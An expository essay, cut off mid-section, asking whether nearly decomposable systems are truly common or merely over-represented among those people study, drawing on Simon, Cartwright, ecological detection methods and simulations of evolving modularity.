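# Are decomposable problems common, or are they only the ones people notice and solve?

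## Nearly decomposable systems and the question Simon left open

Decomposability is the extent to which someone can understand a complicated thing by studying one part at a time. A biochemist relies on it when she takes an enzyme out of a cell and studies it in a test tube, and so does a manager who splits a project among departments. Much of the discussion goes back to *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), a paper Herbert Simon read to the American Philosophical Society. He argued that most of the complex systems people meet in nature and society divide into parts with only weak connections between them. But he left open whether most complex systems really are like that or whether people mostly notice and understand the ones that divide this way.

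A system here is any set of interacting parts that an investigator treats as one thing. Simon did not formally define a complex system, but he had in mind one with many parts whose interactions make the behavior of the whole hard to infer, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws that govern them. He used "hierarchy" to mean a system whose parts are themselves systems, and so on down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses. A hierarchy in this sense does not need anyone in charge, so an organ made of tissues, which are made of cells, is as much a hierarchy as an army is.

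In the philosophy of science, Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* describes decomposition as the attempt to differentiate a system's functional and structural components, and localization as the assignment of particular functions to particular structures. Dividing digestion into breaking food down and absorbing it is decomposition, and then assigning absorption to the small intestine is localization. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* describes a model as mechanistic when it identifies components and makes them responsible for tasks. People also decompose problems by splitting them into subproblems they can work on separately, which is different from decomposing a system.

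### Rooms, cubicles and epsilon

Simon explained near-decomposability with a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature.

The smallest version that works has two rooms with two cubicles each. Room A has cubicles A1 and A2, and room B has B1 and B2. The four form a square, so A1 shares a wall with B1, and A2 shares one with B2. Each entry in the table is an illustrative number that gives how fast one cubicle warms, in degrees per hour, for each degree by which the other is hotter.

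| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large entries sit in two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Every entry outside the blocks is at most 0.01, and Simon called this upper bound epsilon. The system is nearly decomposable because epsilon is small but above zero. If epsilon were zero, the rooms would not affect each other and the system would be fully decomposable.

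Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the two in room B at 16 and 10. After three hours, the cubicles within each room agree to within a few hundredths of a degree, at about 24.65 in room A and 13.35 in room B. The rooms still differ by more than eleven degrees. That difference falls to about one degree after five days and a tenth of a degree after ten.

Simon stated the general result as two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem's behavior depends on the others only in aggregate. In the example, room B's average temperature depends on room A only through room A's average temperature, so after the first few hours an observer needs only one thermometer per room to track the temperatures.

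The mathematics comes from an earlier paper, *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which Simon wrote with the economist Albert Ando. They showed that a nearly decomposable system is the sum of two simpler ones: a set of independent subsystems, which accounts for the short run, and an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem, which accounts for the long run. They used this to justify economists' practice of studying one market while ignoring its weak links to the rest. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, restated the result for a process that moves at random among states and is more likely to move within a block of states than between blocks. After a fairly short run of steps, the process's starting point within its block no longer matters. Much later, the block it started in no longer matters either, but the proportions of time it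 spends in the states within a block stay as the early phase left them, up to a scale factor.

All this holds exactly only as epsilon goes to zero. In a real system, treating the parts as separate introduces an error that varies smoothly with epsilon. Suppose an engineer ignores the heat crossing the wall between the rooms and predicts that room A will settle at its own average, 25 degrees. If epsilon is 0.01, she is wrong by about a third of a degree after three hours. If epsilon is 0.1, she is wrong by 2.7 degrees at the same moment. If epsilon is 1, heat crosses the wall as easily as it crosses a partition, and the rooms no longer act as separate parts. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out the accuracy of the approximation in general. It depends on epsilon and on properties of the blocks, including how strongly each block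 resists being split further.

So whether a system is decomposable depends on how much error is tolerable and at what level of detail. Simon's clearest example is chemistry. Covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. If epsilon is just below the strength of a covalent bond, matter separates into molecules. If it is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, many of those molecules count as joined. The economy is harder to separate this way. Most prices depend mainly on a few other prices, but consumption has strong links to nearly every industry, and Simon had to loosen his definition to include it.

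Simon also wrote that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable dynamic systems are nearly decomposable, and fewer still if epsilon must be very small. The apparent frequency of such systems in nature therefore needs explaining.

### Why division makes problems solvable

Simon illustrated the gain from dividing a problem into parts with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries the 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations blindly should expect to go through about half of them, 5 × 10¹⁹. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 trials per dial and 500 altogether. At one trial a second, the blind search takes about 1.6 trillion years and the dial-by-dial search a little over eight minutes.

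The clicks let a thief set each dial separately, so the numbers of settings add instead of multiplying. Simon thought that ordinary problem solving works similarly, because signs of progress, such as a lemma that brings a proof closer, let people keep a partial result and continue from there. He conceded that the safe example may overstate the benefit, since it treats every arrangement as equally probable, and few real searches are as blind as the first thief's.

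The safe also shows that a decomposable system can pose a problem that is not decomposable. Each dial has a correct setting that does not depend on where the others stand, so the system is decomposable whether the safe is sound or defective. But the thief can work on one dial at a time only if the dials click, because otherwise he learns nothing about any one of them until all ten are right. Feedback on the parts makes the problem divisible, and the independence of the parts does not guarantee that feedback.

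Conversely, a problem can decompose without localization. If we remove the insulation from the wall in the example above, all four shared walls have a coefficient of 1, and nothing distinguishes room A from room B. The problem of forecasting the temperatures still divides. The starting values of 30, 20, 16 and 10 are an average of 19 plus three patterns: the A side is 6 degrees above average and the B side 6 below; the front pair (A1 and B1) is 4 above and the back pair 4 below; one diagonal pair is 1 above and the other 1 below. Because heat flow obeys a linear law, each pattern fades at a fixed rate regardless of the other two, so three people could each forecast one pattern and add up their answers at the end. But each pattern covers the whole building, so none can be assigned to a single room or cubicle.

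*The Uneasy Organizational Matching*, a working paper on how firms divide up problem solving, separates tasks that split into subproblems, which groups can solve in parallel, from tasks that need a single integrated effort, which is slower and has to search a wider space. It also distinguishes the true structure of a task from the organization's representation of it, and the two need not match. An investigator studying nature can likewise mistake a decomposable problem for one that needs an integrated effort, or the reverse.

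### The passage on comprehensibility

Simon's doubt takes up a few sentences near the end of his discussion of near-decomposability. They contain three claims that are easy to run together:

- Many complex systems are nearly decomposable.
- This is a major reason why people can understand them, describe them and even see them as having parts.
- If there are important complex systems of another kind, they may largely escape observation and understanding, because analyzing them would take more memory and computation than people have.

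Simon's reason for thinking that some complex systems might escape us is easy to check with arithmetic. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts fall into 100 groups of ten, and each group affects the others only as a unit, an investigator has to consider 4,500 pairs within the groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, or 9,450 in all. Without such groups, she has to consider all 499,500 pairs, plus any interactions among three or more parts. How serious an obstacle this is depends on her equipment, so systems that were out of reach in 1962 may no longer be.

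The claim about escape is conditional. Simon did not assert that important systems of the other kind exist, and all three claims could be true together, but they bear on the same observation. If a survey of the systems that science understands found that nearly all of them had weakly connected parts, we would expect that result if the world were mostly built that way. We would expect it equally if half the world's systems were tangled ones that nobody had managed to analyze, so a longer list of well-understood systems does not help us decide.

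Simon saw this problem but left it open: "I shall not try to settle which is chicken and which is egg." He thought the view that people understand the world because it is hierarchic was "at least half the truth," because he had argued separately that complexity which evolves will tend to be hierarchic. He added that it might not be the whole truth. His view therefore rests mainly on a theory about how complex things come into being, and depends little on the survey of known cases.

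One difficulty with the passage is the word "hierarchic." Simon defined it so broadly that even a nylon molecule, a chain of identical links, counts as a limiting case, and it is hard to think of a complex system that his definition would exclude. Near-decomposability is much stricter, because a system can have parts within parts and still have strong connections running across them. When Simon introduced near-decomposability, he said that "at least some kinds" of hierarchic systems come close to it, but in his summary three pages later he attributed it to hierarchies without that qualification. An introduction to a later reprint of the paper, also titled *The architecture of complexity*, notes that cross-cutting connections exist and that Simon "holds the hope" that they matter less than the others.

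The other difficulty is that failing to notice a system is different from failing to understand it. In principle, one could count the systems that people have noticed but cannot explain, because they remain as known puzzles, but this count would miss any system that nobody has recognized as one. Simon's argument from memory and computation explains failures of understanding well enough, but it explains much less about why people would fail to notice a system in the first place.

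A third possibility, which Simon came close to stating a page earlier, is that the way scientists describe systems makes some look more decomposable than they are. People asked to draw a face usually begin with the outline, then add the features, then the details of each feature. Information arranged this way leaves out the relation between a detail of one feature and a detail of another, and Simon remarked that this relation is likely to be lost. If scientists describe organisms and economies in the same way, they could lose such relations too.

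Simon used the idea of near decomposability to answer the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had argued that in a living organism, unlike a crystal, the effects of microscopic structure do not average out, and in time influence the cell at every level. Simon replied in a footnote that biologists need not despair, because one can separate the aspects of microstructure that control slow development from those that control fast metabolism. This is a fair reply if organisms are nearly decomposable, but Elsasser's claim was in effect that they are not. Simon attached the footnote to the sentence in which he allows that systems of the kind Elsasser described might be beyond analysis.

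The philosopher Daniel Little (2013) later criticized the mathematics in *Simon on complexity*, calling the passage a "pre-chaos" view. In a nonlinear system a small initial difference can grow into a large one, which casts doubt on any attempt to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. The objection has force because the matrix in the heat example describes a linear system, in which a weak link has a weak effect throughout the short run. This may not hold when the link is to something unstable. Little's evidence that social systems actually behave like this is weaker. He speculates about the Arab Spring uprisings and reports an impression of what contemporary theorists believe. He also notes that Simon did not change his position on near-decomposability when he took up chaos theory in the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*.

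Late in his life, Simon seems to have worried less that nearly decomposable systems might look common only because people fail to notice or understand the others. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) starts from the premise that all multicelled organisms appear to be nearly decomposable, with much faster interactions within components than between them at every level, and tries to explain why this property is ubiquitous.

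## What a selection effect would be and how large it would have to be

Simon's late premise, that all multicelled organisms appear to be nearly decomposable, covers only the organisms that biologists have described. Suppose a record of all the complex systems that people have studied showed the same pattern. At least four explanations would fit:

- Prevalence: most systems really do divide this way.
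- Omission: many systems do not, but people overlook them, avoid them, fail to explain them or never publish what they found.
- Misdescription: the record contains systems that do not divide, with descriptions that divide them anyway.
- Construction: people built the systems so that they would divide, or isolated them until they did.

Only omission is a selection effect in the strict sense, because it is the only case in which a system's structure changes its chance of entering the record. Misdescription means that the system is recorded incorrectly. Construction produces accurate records, but they are weak evidence about systems that nobody built or isolated. All four could operate together, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

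### Systems that people build or shield

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that people engineer much of the order that science describes. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World* (1999), she holds that a law of nature, in the sense of a dependable regularity, needs a "nomological machine", a set of components whose arrangement, capacities and surroundings stay stable enough that running it repeatedly yields regular behavior. A battery is one such machine. The sun and Mars form another, in which Mars traces an ellipse only as long as no other massive body disturbs it.

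Cartwright calls this absence of interference shielding. The planets are naturally shielded, though imperfectly. Uranus's orbit did not fit predictions, and astronomers found Neptune by revising their account of what was disturbing it. She thinks that in most cases people have to arrange the shielding themselves. *Introduction*, a short later summary of the book, describes experimenters who work hard to exclude every influence they cannot model, and only then expect the law to hold. Engineers who design microchips do the same.

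A nomological machine need not be nearly decomposable. Shielding weakens the links between a system and its surroundings, as the outside walls do in Simon's building, but the parts inside may still affect each other strongly. One of Cartwright's examples is a market, where supply and demand each relate price to quantity. Economists only see the two operating together, which makes it hard to estimate either one. A circuit is easier to analyze because an engineer can describe the capacity of each resistor and capacitor with its own formula, then use standard theorems to work out the current when they are connected.

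Cartwright goes further and writes that if nomological machines are as rare as they seem, not much of what happens in nature is orderly. Construction would then be a large part of the explanation for any record full of well-behaved systems. But her cases are regularities that people already understand, mostly from physics and economics, and she allows that biology might teach different lessons. She gives no count to support her impression that such machines are rare, and Simon gives none for his impression that nearly decomposable systems are common. Her critics can reply that a later theory may account for influences nobody can model today. She grants that this is consistent with the evidence but denies that the evidence supports it.

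Simon's own examples of hierarchy include many that people made: firms, governments, universities, books and pieces of music. He compared the boundaries between departments to the walls in his heat example. He also said that the formal hierarchy of an organization exists only on paper, and that the people in it have many other relations. A survey that draws on organization charts may therefore misdescribe how organizations work, in addition to counting hierarchies that exist because people built them.

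Shielding a system from outside influences can also lead people to misdescribe it. A biochemist who reports how a purified enzyme behaves in a test tube correctly describes a constructed system. If she says the enzyme behaves the same way in a cell, and other molecules there change its behavior, her description is wrong.

### The odds formula

Omission is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. The odds that a system is decomposable are the share of systems that are, divided by the share that are not, so a share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The selection ratio is the chance that a decomposable system enters the record divided by the chance that a non-decomposable one does. Then:

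observed odds = selection ratio × true odds

As an illustration, suppose that half of 1,000 systems are decomposable, and that 45% of the decomposable systems and 5% of the others enter the record. The record then holds 225 decomposable systems and 25 others, so 90% of the systems in it are decomposable. The true odds that a system is decomposable are 1, and the selection ratio is 45%/5% = 9, so the observed odds are 1 × 9 = 9.

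The table runs the calculation backward, from the recorded share to the true one.

| Selection ratio | True share if 90% of the record is decomposable | True share if 99% of the record is decomposable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 75% | 97% |
| 9 | 50% | 92% |
| 18 | 33% | 85% |
| 99 | 8% | 50% |

To bring the true share down to half, the selection ratio has to equal the observed odds, which are 99 to 1 for a 99% record and 9 to 1 for a 90% record. Someone who thinks the ratio is unlikely to exceed 10 should therefore conclude from a 99% record that most systems are decomposable, but could not conclude it from a 90% record.

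This calculation changes if we leave out systems that people built. Suppose the record holds 1,000 systems, 900 of them decomposable, and 500 of the 1,000 are machines, firms and laboratory setups, all decomposable. Of the 500 natural systems, 400 are decomposable, which is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A selection ratio of 4 is now enough for the true share in nature to be only half.

The formula assumes that someone can sort systems into two kinds and decide which systems belong in the count, and both are hard to do. The recorded share depends on the value of epsilon that the compiler tolerates. Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are far from rare in nature, and that systems in which every variable is linked with almost equal strength to almost all the others are far rarer. His comparison covers only the two ends of a range and leaves out systems in the middle, such as one with clear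 groups and a few strong links between them.

The way people decide what counts as one system may also make decomposability look more common than it is. They tend to draw a system's boundary where its links to the rest of the world are weak, so anything with such a boundary is already a separable part of something larger, whatever its internal structure. Things without such a boundary may never be named, and so never counted.

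### Four filters

A selection ratio of 9 or 18 can come from much smaller ratios, because a system has to pass several stages before it enters the record and the ratios at the stages multiply. People have to notice the system, choose to study it, succeed, and publish the result. If a decomposable system is twice as likely as a non-decomposable one to pass each stage, the overall ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If 90% of the systems in the record are decomposable, the true share would then be 36%.

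Suppose 3,600 of 10,000 systems are decomposable. At each of four stages, a decomposable system has a 60% chance of passing, and any other system has a 30% chance. About 467 decomposable systems and 52 others pass all four stages, so the decomposable share rises from 36% to 90%. A scientist who saw only one stage might reasonably call the bias mild.

The ratios can be multiplied only if each one describes the systems that passed the earlier stages. If researchers avoid tangled systems unless they see a way to make progress, the tangled systems they choose will be unusually tractable, and the difference in success rates between tangled and decomposable systems will shrink. Multiplying a ratio for choice by a ratio for success from a random sample of systems would then count part of the same bias twice.

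A stage can also favor non-decomposable systems. A system that defies explanation may attract attention as a famous puzzle, and a journal may prefer a surprising result to another tidy mechanism. If non-decomposable systems were twice as likely to be noticed, while the other three stages each still favored decomposable ones by a factor of 2, the overall ratio would be 4 and the true share would be 69%.

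Simon's argument about the limits of memory and computation gives a reason to expect a bias in which problems people solve, but we need separate evidence that they are also biased in which problems they choose to study, such as biologists' long neglect of many genes they could have studied.

### Misdescription as a separate term

Misdescription does not belong inside the selection ratio, because it acts on systems that have already entered the record. Let m be the share of recorded non-decomposable systems that the record wrongly lists as decomposable. Then:

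observed odds = (selection ratio × true odds + m) / (1 − m)

When m is zero, this is the earlier formula. When the selection ratio is 1, so that neither kind of system is more likely to be recorded, misdescription alone can still produce the 90% figure. If half of 1,000 systems are decomposable and the record describes 80% of the others as decomposable, it will list 900 (500 + 400) as decomposable and 100 as not. The two errors can also combine, so that a selection ratio of 4 with half the recorded non-decomposable systems misdescribed makes an even split appear as 90%. With the ratio of 16 from the four filters, misdescribing one in five recorded non-decomposable systems lowers the implied true share from 36% to about 30%.

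The formula does not account for the opposite mistake, in which an investigator fails to find the parts of a decomposable system and classifies it as not decomposable. Such mistakes would make the record understate how common decomposable systems are.

Wildlife surveys face the same two errors. *Dependent double‐observer method reduces false‐positive errors in auditory avian survey data*, a study of bird counts, distinguishes false negatives, where an observer misses an animal that is present, from false positives, where an observer records one that is absent, and notes that false positives have received far less attention. Even a low rate of false positives can matter. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* found that surveyors misidentified the calls of pikas, small relatives of the rabbit, 4.3% of the time on average, and that ignoring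 false detections raised the estimated share of occupied sites by 9%. The most likely cause was that surveyors had correctly heard a pika that was outside the survey site.

Even a small error rate can mislead people if they repeat a search many times and keep only the positive results. If each visit to an empty site has a 5% chance of producing a false record, ten visits have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Something similar can happen when many groups search a system for separate parts and those that find nothing don't report it.

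### Why more records do not help

If we set misdescription aside, a recorded share of 90% means only that the selection ratio times the true odds equals 9. Adding entries makes the estimate of this product more precise but does not separate the two factors.

Ecologists run into this with databases of sightings. In *OCELOT*, van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026) trained a model of where species occur on sightings from a collection of 2.9 billion records. They treat the rate at which a species is sighted in a place as how much it occurs there multiplied by how much effort observers make to find it. If there are no sightings, either the habitat is unsuitable or nobody looked. According to *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014), you can't work out how many animals there are from such records, however many you have. One popular statistical model does produce an estimate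 of total abundance, but it always equals the number of records in the data set. At best, the records give a relative rate of occurrence (*Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, 2012).

Van Merriënboer and colleagues get around this in the usual way, by assuming that observers put the same effort into every species. The effort then cancels, so a species' share of the records at a place estimates its share of what lives there. They call this an approximation because some species are more conspicuous than others. The same assumption about decomposability would set the selection ratio to 1, but whether it is 1 is in dispute.

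### How ecologists estimate what they miss

The better remedy is to go back to the same places. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, showed how repeated visits can separate absence from failure to detect. Suppose observers visit 100 ponds twice and hear toads on both visits at 15 ponds, on one visit at 30, and on neither at 55. If the chance of hearing toads is the same on each visit to an occupied pond, the counts fit a chance of one half, because single detections are twice as common as double ones. Observers would then miss the toads on both visits at a quarter of the occupied ponds. The 45 ponds where they heard toads would be the other three quarters, so about 60 ponds have toads, including 15 where observers heard none.

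MacKenzie and colleagues applied a more general version to wetlands around Washington and Baltimore, where volunteers listened for three minutes after sundown on repeated visits. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, and the method estimated that toads were present at 49%, with a standard error of about 13 points. For spring peepers, a small frog, the observed share was 83% and the estimate was 85%. So the volunteers found about 70% of the toad sites and 97% of the peeper sites, a selection ratio of about 1.4 in favor of peepers. This ratio can be calculated from the repeated visits, but not from a list of the sites where each species turned up.

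The method assumes that observers never record a species that is absent and that occupancy does not change during the survey. In simulations it gave reasonable results with at least five visits and at least a 30% chance of detection on each. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when the chance is below 15%, there are fewer than seven visits and the estimate is close to full occupancy, because it is then hard to tell an empty site from one where the species was missed.

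Unequal chances of detection cause a deeper problem. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) examines the related method of marking animals and seeing how many turn up again. It shows that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes, so even huge samples do not decide between them. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows that the problem is plainest when some animals have no chance of capture, but persists when every animal has some chance. In the pond example, 20 of the silent ponds could hold toads that never call without changing the observers' notes. Simon's worry, in its strongest form, concerns systems that, like these toads, would never be detected.

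### What would play this part for decomposability

The nearest equivalent to a planned survey is a list of attempts drawn up before the outcomes are known. A funder's complete list of approved projects would work if someone followed every project to its end, including the abandoned ones. We could use such a list to measure the filters of success and publication, but not those of noticing and choice, because researchers have already noticed and chosen the problems on it. It is still better than memory. Cartwright warns against using striking successes in the history of science to predict how far theories will extend, because there have been "hosts and hosts of failures."

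Following up the failures is also difficult because a team that finds no separate parts may have studied a system without any or may have missed them. Wildlife surveys have a similar problem when they find no animals. *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* uses a formula for how many visits would detect an animal with a chosen probability if it is there. If each visit has a 30% chance of detecting the animal, nine visits are enough for a 95% chance overall. If each has a 5% chance, it takes 59. The formula assumes that the visits are independent, so nine laboratories that use the same technique would count for fewer than nine visits. Positive evidence of strong links between the supposed parts, for instance from disturbing one and measuring the others, would be more informative than a run of failures.

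Misdescription needs a different kind of check. One is to run a method on a null model, such as a network with randomly rearranged connections, and see whether it still reports modules. Another is to run it on systems whose structure is already known. *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence*, a paper on bats, explains that models that allow for misidentification need either some sites of known status or a measured error rate for the detector. One bat study used netted animals as its confirmed cases, though even those identifications may not be certain.

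For decomposability, a sample of known systems would need to include tangled ones, but the systems whose structure people know best are mostly ones they built, usually in parts. A programmer can simulate tangled systems by connecting everything strongly to everything else. If a method divides 20% of these simulated systems into separate parts, then 20% is a first estimate of m, at least for real systems that resemble the simulated ones.

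To counter the filter of choice, researchers can examine every member of a class fixed in advance, such as all the genes of one organism, instead of only those that look promising. This removes their discretion within the class, but it does not help with systems that belong to no class anyone has defined.

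## Reasons to think decomposable systems really are common

A record of solved cases gives only the selection ratio multiplied by the true odds, so estimating the true odds requires another kind of evidence. The processes that produce complex systems may provide it. If those processes tend to produce weakly connected parts, decomposable systems should be common whether or not anyone studies them. Simon made two such arguments, one based on how long complex things take to form and the other on how matter binds together. Researchers have since simulated the evolution of networks to see when modules appear.

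### Simon's argument from time

Simon's evolutionary argument has four steps:

1. Complex forms arise from simpler ones.
2. A form that can pass through stable intermediate stages arises far faster than one that cannot.
3. A form that arises through stable intermediates is hierarchic, because the intermediates remain in it as parts.
4. Most of the complex forms that have had time to arise are therefore hierarchic.

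He illustrated the second step with two watchmakers, one of whom has to start a watch again from scratch whenever the phone rings, and then restated the argument for molecules. Parts enter a small volume one at a time, and an unstable cluster has a fixed chance, say 1%, of scattering before the next part arrives. If only the complete cluster of 1,000 parts is stable, about 43 attempts in a million succeed. If instead every ten parts make a stable unit, ten units make a larger one and ten of those make the whole, about nine in ten attempts at each unit succeed.

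Simon estimated that building without stable stages takes about 4,000 times as long as building with them. He counted only five parts' worth of time for each attempt at a unit, but most attempts run to ten, so his assumptions actually give a ratio of about 2,000. The ratio depends heavily on p. It is about 1.5 if p is 0.1%, and about 24 million if p is 2%. So the argument is strong only for things that fall apart easily when half built.

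Simon called his assumptions unrealistic and told readers not to take the number seriously, but he thought it understated the advantage because large unstable clusters are even harder to complete than in his model. In his argument, nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among conceivable systems but common in nature, because most conceivable systems would never have had time to form.

### Whether living things are assembled from finished parts

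The first and third steps fit some biological systems, such as proteins, much better than others. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology and the social sciences, cites the view that animal proteins evolved mainly by shuffling domains, which are sections of a protein that work as units, and only secondarily by slow changes to single amino acids. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, gives examples in which biologists moved or switched a part and it still worked. Subunits of proteins keep their function when fused to other proteins, bacteria follow a different chemical gradient when given a different receptor circuit, and changes to specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. These examples are better evidence than a diagram of connections because someone tested whether the part was separable. But the list leaves out attempts that failed, so we can't use it to estimate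 what share of biological parts behave this way.

Organs, by contrast, evolved together inside whole organisms rather than starting as separate organisms that later joined. An animal's lineage does have stable intermediates, but each is a whole organism, and Simon's argument doesn't require a whole organism to have weakly connected parts.

Reproduction also preserves much of the progress that stable parts preserve in Simon's model. He noted that once a complex form exists, it can be copied indefinitely. If a mutation ruins one offspring, thousands of others still carry the old design, so evolution doesn't have to start again from loose parts. Stability can also have other sources. In Stuart Kauffman's models of gene regulation, some randomly wired networks settle into a few steady patterns of activity, although they weren't built up from smaller stable networks.

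Finished parts may not stay separate after they join. Simon's example of parts that did was Alexander's empire, which broke up after his death into some of the major units that had composed it. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, have become much less separate. They descend from free-living bacteria that entered another cell, so they are a clear case of a stable intermediate becoming a part. But human mitochondria now carry only 37 genes of their own and depend on more than a thousand proteins encoded in the cell's nucleus, so they cannot live alone. They are still a recognizable part, with a membrane around them, but they now have a great many links to the rest of the cell that did not exist before the two systems joined.

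The parts can also change while the function stays the same. According to *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network* (2026), it is increasingly clear that components essential for a function in one species may be absent from another species that performs the same function. This can happen when a cell loses a gene and later mutations make up for the loss. If evolution mostly carried finished parts forward, we would expect this to be unusual.

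So the argument from time works best for molecules and proteins, which do form when parts come together. For organs, tissues and networks of genes, something else would have to keep the connections between parts weak.

### Strong bonds and weak bonds

Simon's physical argument does not depend on evolution. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and combining can use them up. An oxygen atom can form two covalent bonds, but two oxygen atoms that join use both on each other, so oxygen stays a gas of separate molecules. Water molecules also have no covalent bonds left to form, so they act on each other and on dissolved salts only through weaker electrical attraction. Simon applied the same reasoning to astronomy. Electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel out within small systems, so gravity dominates between planets and stars.

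Strongly bound parts also move faster, and this creates the separation between short-run and long-run behavior that near-decomposability requires. Simon gave wave numbers (waves per centimeter, a measure of frequency) of up to about 1,000 for molecular vibrations and 10¹¹ to 10¹² for vibrations of the surface of an atomic nucleus. Chemists can ignore what happens inside the nucleus because it averages out over the much longer time a chemical reaction takes.

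This is the best reason to think that near-decomposability is a fact about the world. It does not depend on which systems anyone chose to study, and it applies to nearly all ordinary matter. But Simon stated that it holds only when combining reduces the number of bonds available. Carbon chains don't meet this condition, because a chain can always take another atom. Diamond doesn't either, because each carbon atom bonds strongly to four neighbors, so no group of atoms smaller than the whole crystal has used up its strong bonds.

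Simon extended the argument to people, who can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot be friends with large numbers of others. These limits cap the number of strong ties each person has but do not sort those ties into groups. If 1,000 people each had ten friends chosen at random from the whole population, there would be no separate circles of friends. Groups form only if one person's friends also tend to be friends with each other. In real societies they often are, but limited attention does not explain why.

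Many weak bonds together can also matter a great deal. Covalent bonds hold a protein's chain together, but much weaker attractions, including many hydrogen bonds, largely determine how the chain folds, and most proteins must fold correctly to work. Paul Cilliers, who introduced the later reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon "a little optimistic" about the links that cut across a hierarchy. These links are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way, and he suggested thinking of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable.

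### Simulations with changing goals

Biologists report modules at every scale. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, a 2012 review, lists proteins, genes, cells, organs and ecosystems. That list is subject to the selection effects described above, but simulations can at least test whether we should expect evolution to produce modules.

Evolution does not reliably produce modular systems when it rewards only good performance. A typical simulation starts with random networks, makes random changes, keeps the networks that perform best and repeats. If the goal stays constant, the resulting network usually has no modules. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) adds that even a network that starts out modular rapidly gains connections that improve its performance and break down its modules.

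In 2005, Kashtan and Alon found that modules do evolve when goals change over time but always combine the same subgoals. They evolved networks, including circuits of logic gates, toward such goals. For example, a network might have to report whether there is an object on the left and one on the right, and later whether there is an object on either side. The networks evolved a module for each subgoal, and when the goal changed, they adapted quickly by rewiring the connections between modules. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) presented an exactly solvable model of this process in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

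A small example shows why it works. Suppose a system has two inputs, x and y, and two outputs, ax + by and cx + dy. It is fully modular if b and c are zero, because each output then depends only on its own input. The first goal is to return 1 and 1 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Any weights with a + b = 1 and c + d = 1 achieve this, including one half for all four, which mixes the inputs completely. Now suppose this goal alternates with a second, which is to return 1 and −1 when the inputs are 1 and −1. The second goal requires a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. The only weights that meet both goals are a = d = 1 and b = c = 0. A population that has to keep switching between the goals does best if it stays near this modular solution.

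The result depends on the goals. Both require each output to match its own input, so the goals already divide the way the system comes to divide. If the second goal had been to return 0 and 0 for inputs of 1 and −1, the only weights that met both goals would all be one half, and switching between the goals would favor a completely mixed system. So the simulations support the claim that modular environments produce modular organisms, but they don't show how many environments are modular.

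The evidence from nature is limited. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* compared the networks of chemical reactions in different bacteria and found that they were more modular in species whose environments vary more. In 2013, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* re-examined that link.

Other simulations suggest that changing goals are not enough to produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) modeled hosts and parasites that evolve against each other, so the hosts' target pattern of gene activity keeps alternating. No combination of parameters increased modularity, even when only half the genes took part in the contest. How mutations work also matters. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular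 goals led to modules when a mutation multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number, but not when it added one. Multiplying 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, so a weak connection stays weak, whereas adding 0.5 makes it strong. According to the same paper, multiplication is the better model of biological mutation, which helps Kashtan and Alon's case. However, researchers who later tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment reported that the result had not so far replicated as described.

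A related explanation does not require a changing environment. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) points out that a plant or animal's cells share one set of genes but use it differently in different tissues. A network that must acquire a new pattern of gene activity while keeping an old one benefits from being able to change some genes without disturbing the rest. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), selection for a second pattern raised the average modularity score from about −0.16 to 2.46, and the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections. This pressure applies to every organism with specialized cells, so it probably explains more cases than one that depends on goals changing in the right way.

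### Simulations with a cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler explanation, that modules are a by-product of selection for less wiring. They evolved networks to detect whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina contained an object. In one treatment, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other, it also favored shorter connections, though this criterion counted only 25% of the time. They ran 50 trials of each treatment for 25,000 generations.

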